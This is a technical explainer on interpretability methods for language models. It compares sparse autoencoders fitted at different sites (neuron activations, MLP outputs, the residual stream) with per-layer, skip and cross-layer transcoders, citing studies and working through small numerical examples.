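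The same packing geometry applies to the residual stream, because the limits on overlap do not depend on how a feature is read. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) argues that a layer can store and compute with roughly d² features, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is far more than d but far fewer than the exponential number that early work suggested. In strongly superposed toy models, Liu and colleagues found that the loss was roughly proportional to the number of active features and, over a wide range of conditions, to 1/d. This matches the scaling of k/d, although their models had an output ReLU.

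Sparsity also matters, because fewer active features mean less noise for any readout. It helps a linear readout less, because rarer features also have less variance to recover. In the opposite pair, for example, the linear score stays at one half as the features become rarer. Weight decay also influences how many features a model represents, and Liu and colleagues could change that number by adjusting weight decay alone.

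The toy model's preference for negative over positive overlap does not carry over to linear readers, for which both signs cause errors of the same size. Its assumption that features are never negative does not carry over either, because gated neurons can write large positive or negative multiples of the same vector. A readout of −0.8 in the residual stream might therefore be interference, a different feature stored in the opposite direction, or a negative value of the feature being read. Setting it to zero would be right only in the first two cases, and only if we wanted to read that feature alone.

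## Fitting sparse autoencoders to neuron activations, MLP outputs or the residual stream

A sparse autoencoder computes each feature's activation with a dot product, a bias and a ReLU, as the toy model of superposition does. But researchers train it on vectors from an already trained language model, so they must choose which vectors to record. Most record a layer's neuron activations, its MLP output or the residual stream. The training procedure is the same at all three sites, but the learned directions mean different things.

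### The autoencoder and its loss

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, set out the version that later work treats as the baseline. For a recorded vector v, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_e(v − b_d) + b_e)

v̂ = W_d f + b_d

and training minimises the average of

‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The vector f holds the feature activations and usually has many more entries than v. Column i of W_d is the direction of feature i, so the reconstruction v̂ is a fixed bias plus a few directions, each scaled by its feature's activation. The penalty λ Σ f_i keeps most feature activations at zero. Every direction must have length one. Otherwise, the SAE could halve all its activations and double all its directions, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

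The sparsity penalty also makes the SAE underestimate active features. If a single feature of true size a is active and the SAE estimates its size as f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. The SAE drops any feature weaker than λ/2. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) largely fixed this in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by separating the decision about whether a feature is active from the estimate of its size, and applying the penalty only to the decision.

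If features overlap, the encoder direction used to detect a feature must differ from its decoder direction, which is what the feature adds to the vector. Suppose two features have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and both have value 1, so that v = (1.6, 0.8). The dot product of v with each decoder direction is 1.6. Encoder directions of (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) give the correct value of 1 for both features.

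This loss does not depend on the coordinate axes. If we rotate all the recorded vectors and rotate the SAE's weights to match, both terms stay the same. An SAE therefore has no built-in bias towards neurons. If its directions still line up with neurons, the cause must be the activations or possibly the optimiser. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs with Adam, which does depend on the axes.

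The loss depends on the scale of the vectors. Making every vector ten times longer multiplies the squared error by 100 but the penalty by only 10, so the same penalty coefficient λ has a tenth of the effect. For some of their SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues divided the squared error by the average squared length of the vectors to make training settings transfer better.

### Nonzero means and large coordinates

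GELU and ReLU activations have a nonzero mean, which is why the SAE needs the bias b_d. In the earlier Gaussian example for GPT-2 small, the mean activation vector has a length of about 15.6 and accounts for 19 percent of the average squared length. The bias can reconstruct this vector without any sparsity penalty. Without the bias, the SAE would need a feature that is active on every token, which would add about 15.6λ per token to the loss.

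Subtracting the decoder bias b_d from the encoder's input adds no flexibility, because the encoder bias b_e could absorb the difference. But Bricken and colleagues found that their SAEs did poorly on toy problems with an offset unless they had a bias at both the encoder's input and the decoder's output.

The best bias can differ from the mean. If a neuron's activation is 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.01. But if a feature accounts for the active tokens, the bias should be 0, the neuron's value on all the others. Bricken and colleagues initialized the bias to the geometric median of the vectors, the point with the smallest average distance to them. Rare large values shift the geometric median less than the mean.

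Large coordinates matter because the reconstruction loss squares each error. In the earlier example of a 768-dimensional vector with one coordinate 24 times larger than the rest, that coordinate makes up 43 percent of the squared length. If it hardly varies between tokens, the SAE's bias can reconstruct it, and its size does little harm. But if it varies in proportion to its size, a 10 percent error on it adds as much to the loss as leaving out nearly six ordinary coordinates. The SAE will then use its features to reconstruct that coordinate first, whether or not the model makes much use of it.

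Because the loss is the same after a rotation, this applies equally to a direction of high variance that lies between the axes.

### Neuron activations

A researcher can analyse an attention-only transformer without decomposing all its hidden states, but an MLP layer's nonlinearity makes that much harder. Bricken and colleagues therefore began with neuron activations. They used a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 ReLU neurons, and recorded the neurons' activations just after the ReLU. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of these activation vectors and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features.

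One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. The single neuron that correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second transformer with a different random seed found a very similar feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

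The Arabic feature's direction has coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. A ReLU neuron can't have a negative activation, so this direction couldn't occur by itself as a pattern of activity. A negative coefficient means the neuron is less active than one would predict from the bias and the other active features.

*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (Nanda, 2023) repeated the experiment on a one-layer GELU model with 2,048 neurons and a 512-dimensional residual stream, using an SAE with 16,384 features. Zeroing the layer's activations raises the model's loss. Replacing them with the SAE's reconstructions instead avoided 92 percent of that increase. Replacing them with their mean, which uses no features, avoided 25 percent, more than a quarter of the SAE's apparent success.

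Nanda then measured how many neurons each feature uses. He left out about 60 percent of the features, which were active on fewer than one token in 10,000 and did not seem interpretable. For each remaining feature, he calculated what share of the decoder direction's squared length came from its largest coefficients:

- 3.9 percent of the features depended mainly on one neuron.
- 4.0 percent depended mainly on about two to ten neurons.
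- 92.1 percent were dense, meaning that the top ten neurons supplied less than 35 percent.

This is a loose definition of dense. In a random direction, the top ten of 2,048 neurons would supply only about 5 percent.

The decoder directions were also far from random. Almost all had higher kurtosis over the neurons than Gaussian vectors do. The highest value was about 1,700, while a direction with all its weight on one neuron would have a kurtosis of 2,043, so one neuron supplies roughly 91 percent of the squared length of the highest-kurtosis direction. Dense features can also have high kurtosis. If ten neurons each supply 3 percent of the squared length and the others look Gaussian, the direction counts as dense but has an excess kurtosis of about 17.

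The neuron axes therefore matter even for features that no small group of neurons represents. However, Nanda could not rule out that the SAE adds noise to directions that are much sparser. He also reported a bug that stopped the decoder directions from having length one, which may have affected other results.

### Errors that the rest of the model can't see

The down-projection W_out in Nanda's model has 512 rows and 2,048 columns, so its rank is at most 512. Its null space therefore has at least 1,536 dimensions, or 75 percent of the neuron space. Adding a vector from the null space to the neuron activations leaves the MLP output unchanged. Bricken and colleagues' model also has four neurons per residual dimension (512 and 128), as does GPT-2 small.

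An SAE trained on neuron activations can be penalized for errors that don't affect the model. Suppose two neurons write the same vector to the residual stream, so that only the sum of their activations matters. The activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) then have identical effects on the model, but an SAE that reconstructs one as the other has a squared error of 8. The SAE may therefore use features to distinguish them.

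The null space consists of directions rather than individual neurons, so each of the 2,048 neurons can still affect the output. The 75 percent figure counts all dimensions equally, although the activations may vary much more along some than others. Discarding dimensions does not always destroy information. If only one neuron is active at a time and every neuron writes in a different direction, the active neuron can still be identified from the output.

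Nanda found that a large part of the SAE's encoder and decoder vectors lay in the null space. For random directions, the share would be close to 75 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. The actual shares varied much more, so some features could affect the rest of the model considerably more than others.

In ReLU and gated layers, an SAE fitted to neuron activations also depends on each neuron's arbitrary scale. If we multiply one neuron's activations by 100 and divide its output weights by 100, the model behaves exactly as before, but that neuron's errors count 10,000 times as much in the SAE's loss. An SAE fitted to the MLP output avoids both problems.

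### Factorising the activations

Another way to fit neuron activations is to make each feature use few neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, arrange the activations in a matrix A with one row per neuron and one column per token. They approximate it as

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature's pattern over neurons, with coefficients that may have either sign. Each column of Y holds the feature activations on one token, which can't be negative. The method also makes the columns of Z sparse, so each feature uses few neurons, whereas an SAE's penalty only limits how many features are active on a token.

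In experiments on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the models' output better than SAE features did, which is good evidence that small groups of neurons can be useful units. This is consistent with Nanda's finding that most features are dense, because the factorisation was designed to find sparse ones.

### Can features spread over many neurons do the computing?

Nanda wrote that he could understand a neuron as adding up evidence and comparing it with a threshold, but had no idea how to think about features that are spread densely over neurons. *Some additional SAE thoughts*, a post by a researcher who had worked on an early SAE paper, turns this unease into an argument:

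1. A linear map can't make new information available to a linear reader, so the layer's real work must happen in the nonlinearity.
2. A feature spread over many neurons changes each one only slightly.
3. Over such a small change, a neuron is almost linear.
4. Dense features therefore can't be where the computation happens.

The post's author later rejected this argument. Spreading a feature evenly over n neurons divides its effect on each one by √n, not by n. If the model makes the feature √n times larger, each neuron is back in the range where it is clearly nonlinear.

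We can test this with GELU. Near zero,

GELU(z) ≈ z/2 + 0.40z²

A feature of size c that is spread evenly over n neurons, all at a pre-activation of 0, moves each one by c/√n. If we then read the neuron activations along the same direction, we get

c/2 + 0.40c²/√n

The linear term doesn't depend on n, but the quadratic term shrinks as n grows. The table gives exact values, where "nonlinear part" means everything beyond c/2.

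| Neurons | Feature size | Change per neuron | Linear part | Nonlinear part | Nonlinear share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 41% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 7% |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 3.41 | 41% |

So the reply is right for a feature that is active alone. The post adds two conditions.

First, the feature must push most neurons in the same direction. The quadratic term is positive whether a neuron goes up or down, so if half of the coefficients are negative, the contributions cancel in the readout. A later layer can read the neurons along a different direction, however, so the post goes too far in concluding that directions with balanced signs are of little use to a nonlinearity.

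Suppose features A and B each push 100 neurons up or down in balanced, unrelated patterns. A later layer could add the activations of neurons that A and B push the same way and subtract the activations of those they push opposite ways. With both features at size 10 and a readout direction of length one, the result is about 4.8 if both are present and 0 if only one is. This computes whether A and B occur together without any neuron dedicated to the task. The features have to be large, however, because the result is only 0.08 when both are present at size 1.

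The second condition is that few other features are active. Suppose 50 features of this size are active, and the other 49 each push every neuron up or down by 1 at random. Their combined effect on a neuron has a standard deviation of 7, compared with the push of 1 from the feature we are reading. Averaged over the effects of the other features, the nonlinear share of this feature's readout falls from 41 percent to about 5 percent. The post reports a similar trade-off in simulations. Spreading features over more neurons leaves room for more directions that are nearly orthogonal, but fewer features can be active before the response becomes almost linear.

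Dense features can therefore take part in nonlinear computation, but finding one in neuron activations doesn't show that it does. GELU's output includes a linear term equal to half its input. A feature already in the residual stream will usually affect many pre-activations, and this term copies it into the neuron activations, where an SAE may find it as a dense feature even if the layer has computed nothing new about it. To tell copied features from newly computed ones, we have to compare the layer's output with its input, as transcoders do.

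### MLP outputs

An SAE trained on an MLP output of GPT-2 small reconstructs 768 numbers per token, compared with 3,072 for the neuron activations. Each direction the SAE learns is one that the layer writes to the residual stream, and the reconstruction loss measures errors by how much they change the stream.

The coordinates can have either sign and may look Gaussian, but an SAE can still find features there because it is trained to find rarely active directions, which need not lie on the axes. The mean is usually nonzero here too, so b_d is still useful.

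An SAE fitted to the narrower vector needs fewer parameters. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an SAE for 10,000 neurons, with 100 times as many features as neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. With the same number of features and a vector a quarter as wide, it would have about 5 billion.

Many patterns of neuron activations can give the same MLP output, so the output doesn't uniquely determine the activations. Multiplying the directions of a dictionary for neuron activations by W_out always gives a dictionary for the output, but an output dictionary can't generally be converted back. Nanda guessed that the down-projection would not greatly change which features an SAE finds, and thought the MLP output was probably the better site, but he considered it only after training his own SAEs.

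### The residual stream and its dense features

Later layers may be able to read a direction learned from the residual stream, but that direction could have come from any earlier layer or from several together. The residual stream also contains the outlier dimensions, so the effect of large coordinates on the squared error matters more here than for neuron activations or MLP outputs.

Some directions may also represent partly computed features. *Some additional SAE thoughts* describes a small residual network trained to learn a fixed answer for each pair of inputs. The loss fell steadily from layer to layer, and most answers became correct only near the last layer. If language models build features gradually too, an SAE in a middle layer may have to use some of its features to represent intermediate states with no clear meaning. But the experiment was very simple, and the post does not present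 it as decisive.

SAEs are supposed to find rarely active features, but in the residual stream they also find dense ones, active on a large share of tokens. These are different from Nanda's dense features, which use many neurons but may seldom be active. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features active on more than 10 percent of tokens, mainly in Google's open model Gemma 2 2B.

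Many of these features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. The SAE's ReLU prevents negative feature activations, so a quantity that varies in both directions around the bias needs one feature for each side. If the quantity is Gaussian, each feature could be active on up to half of all tokens, or on 16 percent if it activates only for values more than one standard deviation from the centre.

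Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features are an artefact of training by removing the subspace those features span from the activations of layer 25 and training a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect. So the dense features reflect something in the residual stream. A control subspace with equal variance would have been a stronger test, since squared error gives more weight to high-variance directions, whatever they represent.

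The researchers identified what several groups of dense features do. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter. One group almost entirely reconstructs the directions in which the residual stream varies most, as expected from the squared error.

Another group of features lies largely in directions that have little direct effect on the logits through the unembedding. These features can still affect the output through normalisation. A large component in these directions makes the vector longer, so RMSNorm divides it by a larger number, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model's prediction less certain. Removing one pair of these features made predictions more certain, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the normalisation factor fixed.

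A frequently active (dense) SAE feature is not necessarily a failure, because some of the information in the residual stream is not sparse. A token's position in its sentence, for example, is relevant on every token.

### Comparing SAEs across sites

Researchers usually measure an SAE's accuracy by the loss recovered. They replace the original vectors with the SAE's reconstructions and compare the rise in the model's loss with the rise from setting those vectors to zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that this measure is misleading for comparing SAEs at different sites, and their results for layer 20 of Gemma-7B show that the problem is serious.

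| Site | Active features per token | Loss increase from zeroing | Loss increase with the SAE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 67 | 17.05 | 0.119 | 99.3% |
| MLP output | 75 | 0.146 | 0.013 | 91.4% |

The residual stream SAE has the better score but increases the loss about nine times as much. Zeroing the stream destroys nearly everything the model has computed, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommend reporting the increase in loss itself. Even then, the comparison between the two SAEs isn't fair, because the MLP output SAE replaces only what a single layer adds and leaves the rest of the stream intact.

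They also had people judge whether 342 features from two models were interpretable, and found no significant difference between the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs (p = 0.92). The sample was small for detecting modest differences. They trained SAEs on neuron activations too, but only in Nanda's one-layer model, so the study doesn't compare neuron activations with the other sites in the same model.

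Interpretability is not a reliable way to choose where to fit an SAE. When Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a transformer with randomised weights, its features had a higher median score on an automated interpretability test than those from the trained model. Many of the randomised model's features responded to just one token. Human raters preferred the trained model's features, but the automated result shows that an SAE can find patterns in the text that the model has not learned.

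*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) reports that SAEs on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of the same layer learn different features. This is expected, since the residual stream also contains the outputs of every earlier layer.

Many researchers use SAEs that someone else has trained. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including those that Sun and colleagues studied. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a successor for ten Gemma 3 models, with transcoders and with SAEs for the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of every layer. It does not cover neuron activations. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page also lists crosscoders, which fit the residual stream at four layers together, so they may help with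 features that persist or develop across layers.

### Which site suits which question

| Site | Numbers per token, GPT-2 small | What a learned direction is | Question it can help answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron activations | 3,072 | A pattern of activity over one layer's neurons | Which neurons take part when the layer responds to a concept? | Whether the rest of the model can see the pattern |
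| MLP output | 768 | A vector that one layer writes | What does this layer add to the residual stream? | Which neurons produced it, and from what input |
| Residual stream | 768 | Something present at this depth, whichever layers wrote it | What information is available to later layers? | Where the model computed it, and whether later layers use it |

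## Transcoders: modelling the step across the nonlinearity

An SAE fitted to an MLP's output can find the vectors the layer writes, but not what caused the layer to write them, because it never receives the layer's input. A transcoder receives the input and predicts the output. Other researchers had proposed the idea earlier, but *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) reported the first thorough test of it.

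### The equations

For an MLP layer with input x, the transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

and training minimises the average of

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

Row i of W_enc is the encoder direction e_i of feature i, and column i of W_dec is its decoder direction d_i. The transcoder's equations are those of an ordinary ReLU MLP, but it has many more hidden units than the layer it approximates, and only a few dozen of them should be active on each token.

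An SAE has nearly the same loss, but its target is its own input. Changing the target removes several of the difficulties with fitting neuron activations. The transcoder doesn't have to reconstruct the 3,072 skewed activations of a GPT-2 small layer, because they aren't in the loss. Errors that the down-projection would discard no longer count, and neither does the arbitrary scale of a ReLU or gated neuron. The transcoder's input and output are both residual stream vectors. The input x is the normalised stream, and the output approximates what the layer adds to the stream.

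The transcoder replaces the model's GELU or gate with its own ReLU or a similar threshold. The neuron axes have no special status in the loss and matter only because the function the transcoder has to learn applies its nonlinearity along them.

### Reading connections from the weights

Suppose feature i belongs to one layer's transcoder and feature j to a later layer's. Feature i adds z_i d_i to the residual stream, and feature j reads the stream with e_j. The direct contribution of i to the pre-activation of j is therefore

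z_i (d_i · e_j)

Only the first factor depends on the text. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 4 adds 2 to the later feature's pre-activation, whatever the text. Normalisation complicates this slightly, because its divisor changes from token to token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) holds the divisor fixed at its value on the prompt being studied.

SAEs don't allow this shortcut. An SAE feature before an MLP layer affects one after it through thousands of neurons, and the strength of each path depends on the slope of GELU at that neuron's pre-activation. That slope can vary from −0.13 to 1.13 between inputs, so we would have to recompute the connection for every input. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine an experiment on one prompt which shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. The experiment wouldn't show whether English surnames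 would activate the later feature too.

The same dot product works with token embeddings. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the highest products included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning by choosing features at random and trying to work out what they respond to without seeing any text. In one case they traced a ninth-layer feature back to features for semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years such as 1973. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations with several references, and the examples that activated it most confirmed this.

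However, many of the dot products are interference weights, the accidental connections described earlier. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games were to features with no clear relation to games. Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together removed many of these unrelated connections. This correction can also remove real inhibitory connections, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is seldom active at the same time.

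### Copying one neuron

A transcoder feature can approximate a single GELU neuron by using the same input weights, bias and output vector w_out. The neuron writes GELU(z) w_out, where z is now its pre-activation, and the feature writes ReLU(z) w_out. GELU and ReLU never differ by more than 0.17, so the change of nonlinearity introduces an error of at most 0.17 times the length of w_out.

If the pre-activation is a standard Gaussian, the root-mean-square error is 0.127 times the length of w_out. The transcoder can also subtract the average difference, 0.117 w_out, in its bias b_dec. This reduces the error to 0.049 times the length of w_out, and the squared error is then 0.7 percent of the variance of the neuron's output.

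In principle, 3,072 features could copy a whole layer of independent neurons like this with the same relative error. But half of them would be active on a typical token, which the sparsity penalty is meant to prevent. Even if every neuron had a mean pre-activation of −1, about 490 would be active. The transcoder's main difficulty is therefore describing the layer's output with few active features, since replacing GELU with ReLU adds very little error.

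Gated neurons are harder to copy. A gated neuron can write large positive or negative multiples of w_out, but a feature's activation is never negative, so the transcoder needs at least two features, with decoders w_out and −w_out. The natural encoders are the sum and the difference of the neuron's two input vectors. With gate value g and linear input u, suppose the activations of the two features are

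ReLU(4(g + u) − 16) and ReLU(4(g − u) − 16)

These match a GeGLU neuron's value and slope almost exactly at g = 4 and u = ±4. Elsewhere the copy is less reliable:

| g | u | GeGLU activation | First feature minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 32 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 16 |

The last row is the worst, because a large u can push the first feature over its threshold even when the gate value is 0. A ReLU applied to a single sum can activate when only one of the terms is large. A wider transcoder could correct such cases with more features, so "two per gated neuron" is a minimum.

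### Transcoders against SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs that reconstruct MLP outputs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, using several sparsity penalties. When substituted into the model, transcoders raised the loss no more than SAEs did at the same sparsity, and sometimes less. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

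They also judged 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. This time they trained the SAE on the MLP's input, so both kinds of feature read the same vector. They rated 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features as interpretable, a difference well within chance. Of the interpretable features, 16 from the SAE but only 6 from the transcoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

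Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a larger difference. They used Llama 3.1 70B to write an explanation of each feature and then to judge, from the explanation, whether highlighted tokens in new examples were ones that activate the feature. They also tested a skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from input to output:

TC(x) = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

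TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. The table gives the accuracy of the judgements and the percentage increase in the model's loss.

| Model | k | Accuracy: SAE | Accuracy: transcoder | Accuracy: skip transcoder | Loss increase: SAE | Loss increase: transcoder | Loss increase: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
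| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 86.9 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 | – | 89.5 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 | – | 85.7 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 | – | 84.6 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

Both kinds of transcoder were more interpretable than the SAE, but the plain transcoder increased the loss more than the SAE did in both direct comparisons. Only the skip transcoder was better than the SAE on both measures. The plain transcoder also did worse with 64 active features than with 32, which suggests that its training went poorly.

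Transcoder features may be more interpretable partly because of where they read from. Paulo and colleagues compared transcoders, which read the MLP input, with SAEs that read the MLP output. When Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs that also read the input, the gap nearly disappeared. However, the earlier finding that people rate residual stream and MLP output features about equally is evidence against this explanation, so the question remains open.

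The skip connection probably helps because much of what an MLP layer does is close to linear. For example, GELU neurons with small pre-activations are nearly linear, and W_skip can reproduce most of their output with no active feature. A plain transcoder with 32 active features is poorly suited to this because, on any one token, a small change in the input can move its output in at most 32 independent directions, compared with up to 768 for the original layer. The disadvantage is that we don't understand the part of the computation that W_skip takes over any better than before. W_skip is a dense matrix that acts on every token, and Paulo and colleagues leave its interpretation to future work.

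A test with a known answer also favours transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model whose MLP layers are sparse by construction, so each output combines at most K of 8,192 fixed vectors. The transcoder beat the SAE on every metric, at two sparsity levels and with several training methods, even though the SAE receives the output directly and could represent those 8,192 vectors exactly. This is probably because the layer selects its active units by thresholding linear functions of its input, as a transcoder does with its features, whereas the SAE has to infer which units were active from the sum of their overlapping vectors. The advantage may be smaller in an ordinary model, whose layers don't have a transcoder's form.

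### Features that write to several layers

With one transcoder per layer, a concept that several layers reinforce appears as a chain of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. They avoid this with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to that layer's MLP output and all later ones:

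ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{m≤ℓ} W_dec^{m→ℓ} a_m

Here a_m contains the activations of the features that read at layer m, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output of layer ℓ. The features use JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

They trained such transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. When it replaced every MLP layer, the model's top prediction stayed the same on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because errors in early layers affect the input of later ones, and because it excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80 percent confidence.

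To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph of the active features and their connections. They add each layer's reconstruction error back as a separate node, so the graph accounts for the model's exact output. The next table compares graphs from cross-layer and per-layer transcoders with 10 million features each.

| | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from prompt to output | 3.7 | 2.3 |
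| Completeness: share of input to important nodes that does not come from errors | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Replacement score: share of influence on the output that we can trace back to the prompt | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The large difference in the last row seems to come almost entirely from the shorter paths. If each link keeps 78 percent of the influence, a path of 3.7 links keeps about 40 percent. At 80 percent per link, a path of 2.3 links keeps about 60 percent. So the two kinds of transcoder explain individual steps about equally well, and the advantage of the cross-layer version depends on whether it is right to skip steps.

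*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds preserved an image model's accuracy about equally well when they replaced MLP layers. Both did badly when they replaced every layer for every token.

### Matching the output by a different computation

The main objection to transcoders is that they can predict a layer's output accurately without computing it the way the layer does. This objection applies less to SAEs, which describe only what a vector contains. A transcoder is supposed to describe a computation, and one that describes it wrongly may fail on inputs unlike its training data.

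*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example in which transcoders are trained to copy a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately. They normally learned the right features, ReLU(x_i) and ReLU(−x_i). But when a single input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, made up 5 percent of the training data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that detected this whole pattern and produced all three outputs at once. The layer has no special computation for this pattern, but the additional feature lets the transcoder represent it more sparsely, with one active feature instead of three.

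The outputs match on that input but respond differently to small changes in it. Each of the layer's three outputs depends only on its own input, while every output of the memorising feature depends equally on all three inputs. The 3-by-3 matrices describing these responses, called Jacobians, have a cosine similarity of only 0.58. Olah found that penalising the difference between the two Jacobians during training removed the memorising feature in this toy model, though it left other features slightly distorted.

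Shabalin and Piotrowski made the same comparison for a trained transcoder on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and found a similarity of about 0.3. That is low, but sparsity alone limits how high it can be. If a 768-by-768 Jacobian responded equally strongly in all directions, the best approximation with 64 active features would have a similarity of only 0.29. Real layers respond unevenly, which makes a higher value possible, so the result is a reason to suspect that the transcoder's mechanism is wrong, but doesn't prove it.

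### The case against cross-layer transcoders

Cross-layer transcoders can fail in another way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) reports that, in a Boolean toy model with a known circuit, they can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones and still match the model's outputs.

A small example shows why training might favour this. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 or 1. Layer 1 computes e = ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 only if a and b are both 1. Layer 2 computes ReLU(e + c − 1), which is 1 only if all three are. When all three are 1, a transcoder that follows these steps has two active features, one per layer. A cross-layer transcoder can manage with two features that both read at layer 1:

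- ReLU(a + b − c − 1) is active only when a and b are 1 and c is 0, and writes e.
- ReLU(a + b + c − 2) is active only when all three are 1, and writes both e and the output of layer 2.

This reproduces both layers exactly on all eight inputs and never has more than one active feature, but layer 2 now seems to compute nothing. If we delete e from the real model's residual stream, the output of layer 2 falls to zero, whereas the transcoder predicts no change.

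The penalty in *Circuit Tracing* favours the shortcut. It depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoder vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, that length is √2 ≈ 1.41, whereas two separate features writing one vector each have lengths that add up to 2. A per-layer transcoder can't reduce its penalty this way, since it needs an active feature at layer 2 whenever layer 2 writes something. But that feature might still read a, b and c from the stream instead of e.

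Lange and colleagues found preliminary evidence in real language models that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Nobody knows the true circuit in a real model, so the disagreement doesn't show which explanation is wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged the risk. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph contains Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other from layer to layer, but the cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. They therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the real model. Features with more influence on another feature in the graph tended to affect it more in these tests (a rank correlation of 0.72). The effects of a change matched the predicted direction fairly well one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but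 the errors grew considerably over further layers. These results support using the graphs to find mechanisms worth testing, particularly between nearby layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski add some indirect evidence for the objection. In two open cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. This evidence may be weaker than it looks, because a feature that several layers really compute together wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

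*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a useful check for transcoders that doesn't require a known circuit. The three tests are replacing a single MLP layer with a transcoder, replacing all MLP layers while giving each transcoder the original model's input, and replacing all of them while letting errors carry forward. Transcoders that reproduced every layer's computation exactly would do about equally well in all three.

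### When to use which

A transcoder is the better choice for studying how an MLP layer turns its input into its output, or for tracing a behaviour through several layers. It also makes SAEs on MLP outputs largely unnecessary for these purposes, as Paulo and colleagues argue. Per-layer transcoders are safer than cross-layer ones for studying the intermediate steps. Cross-layer transcoders give shorter graphs, which are easier to read but need more checking.

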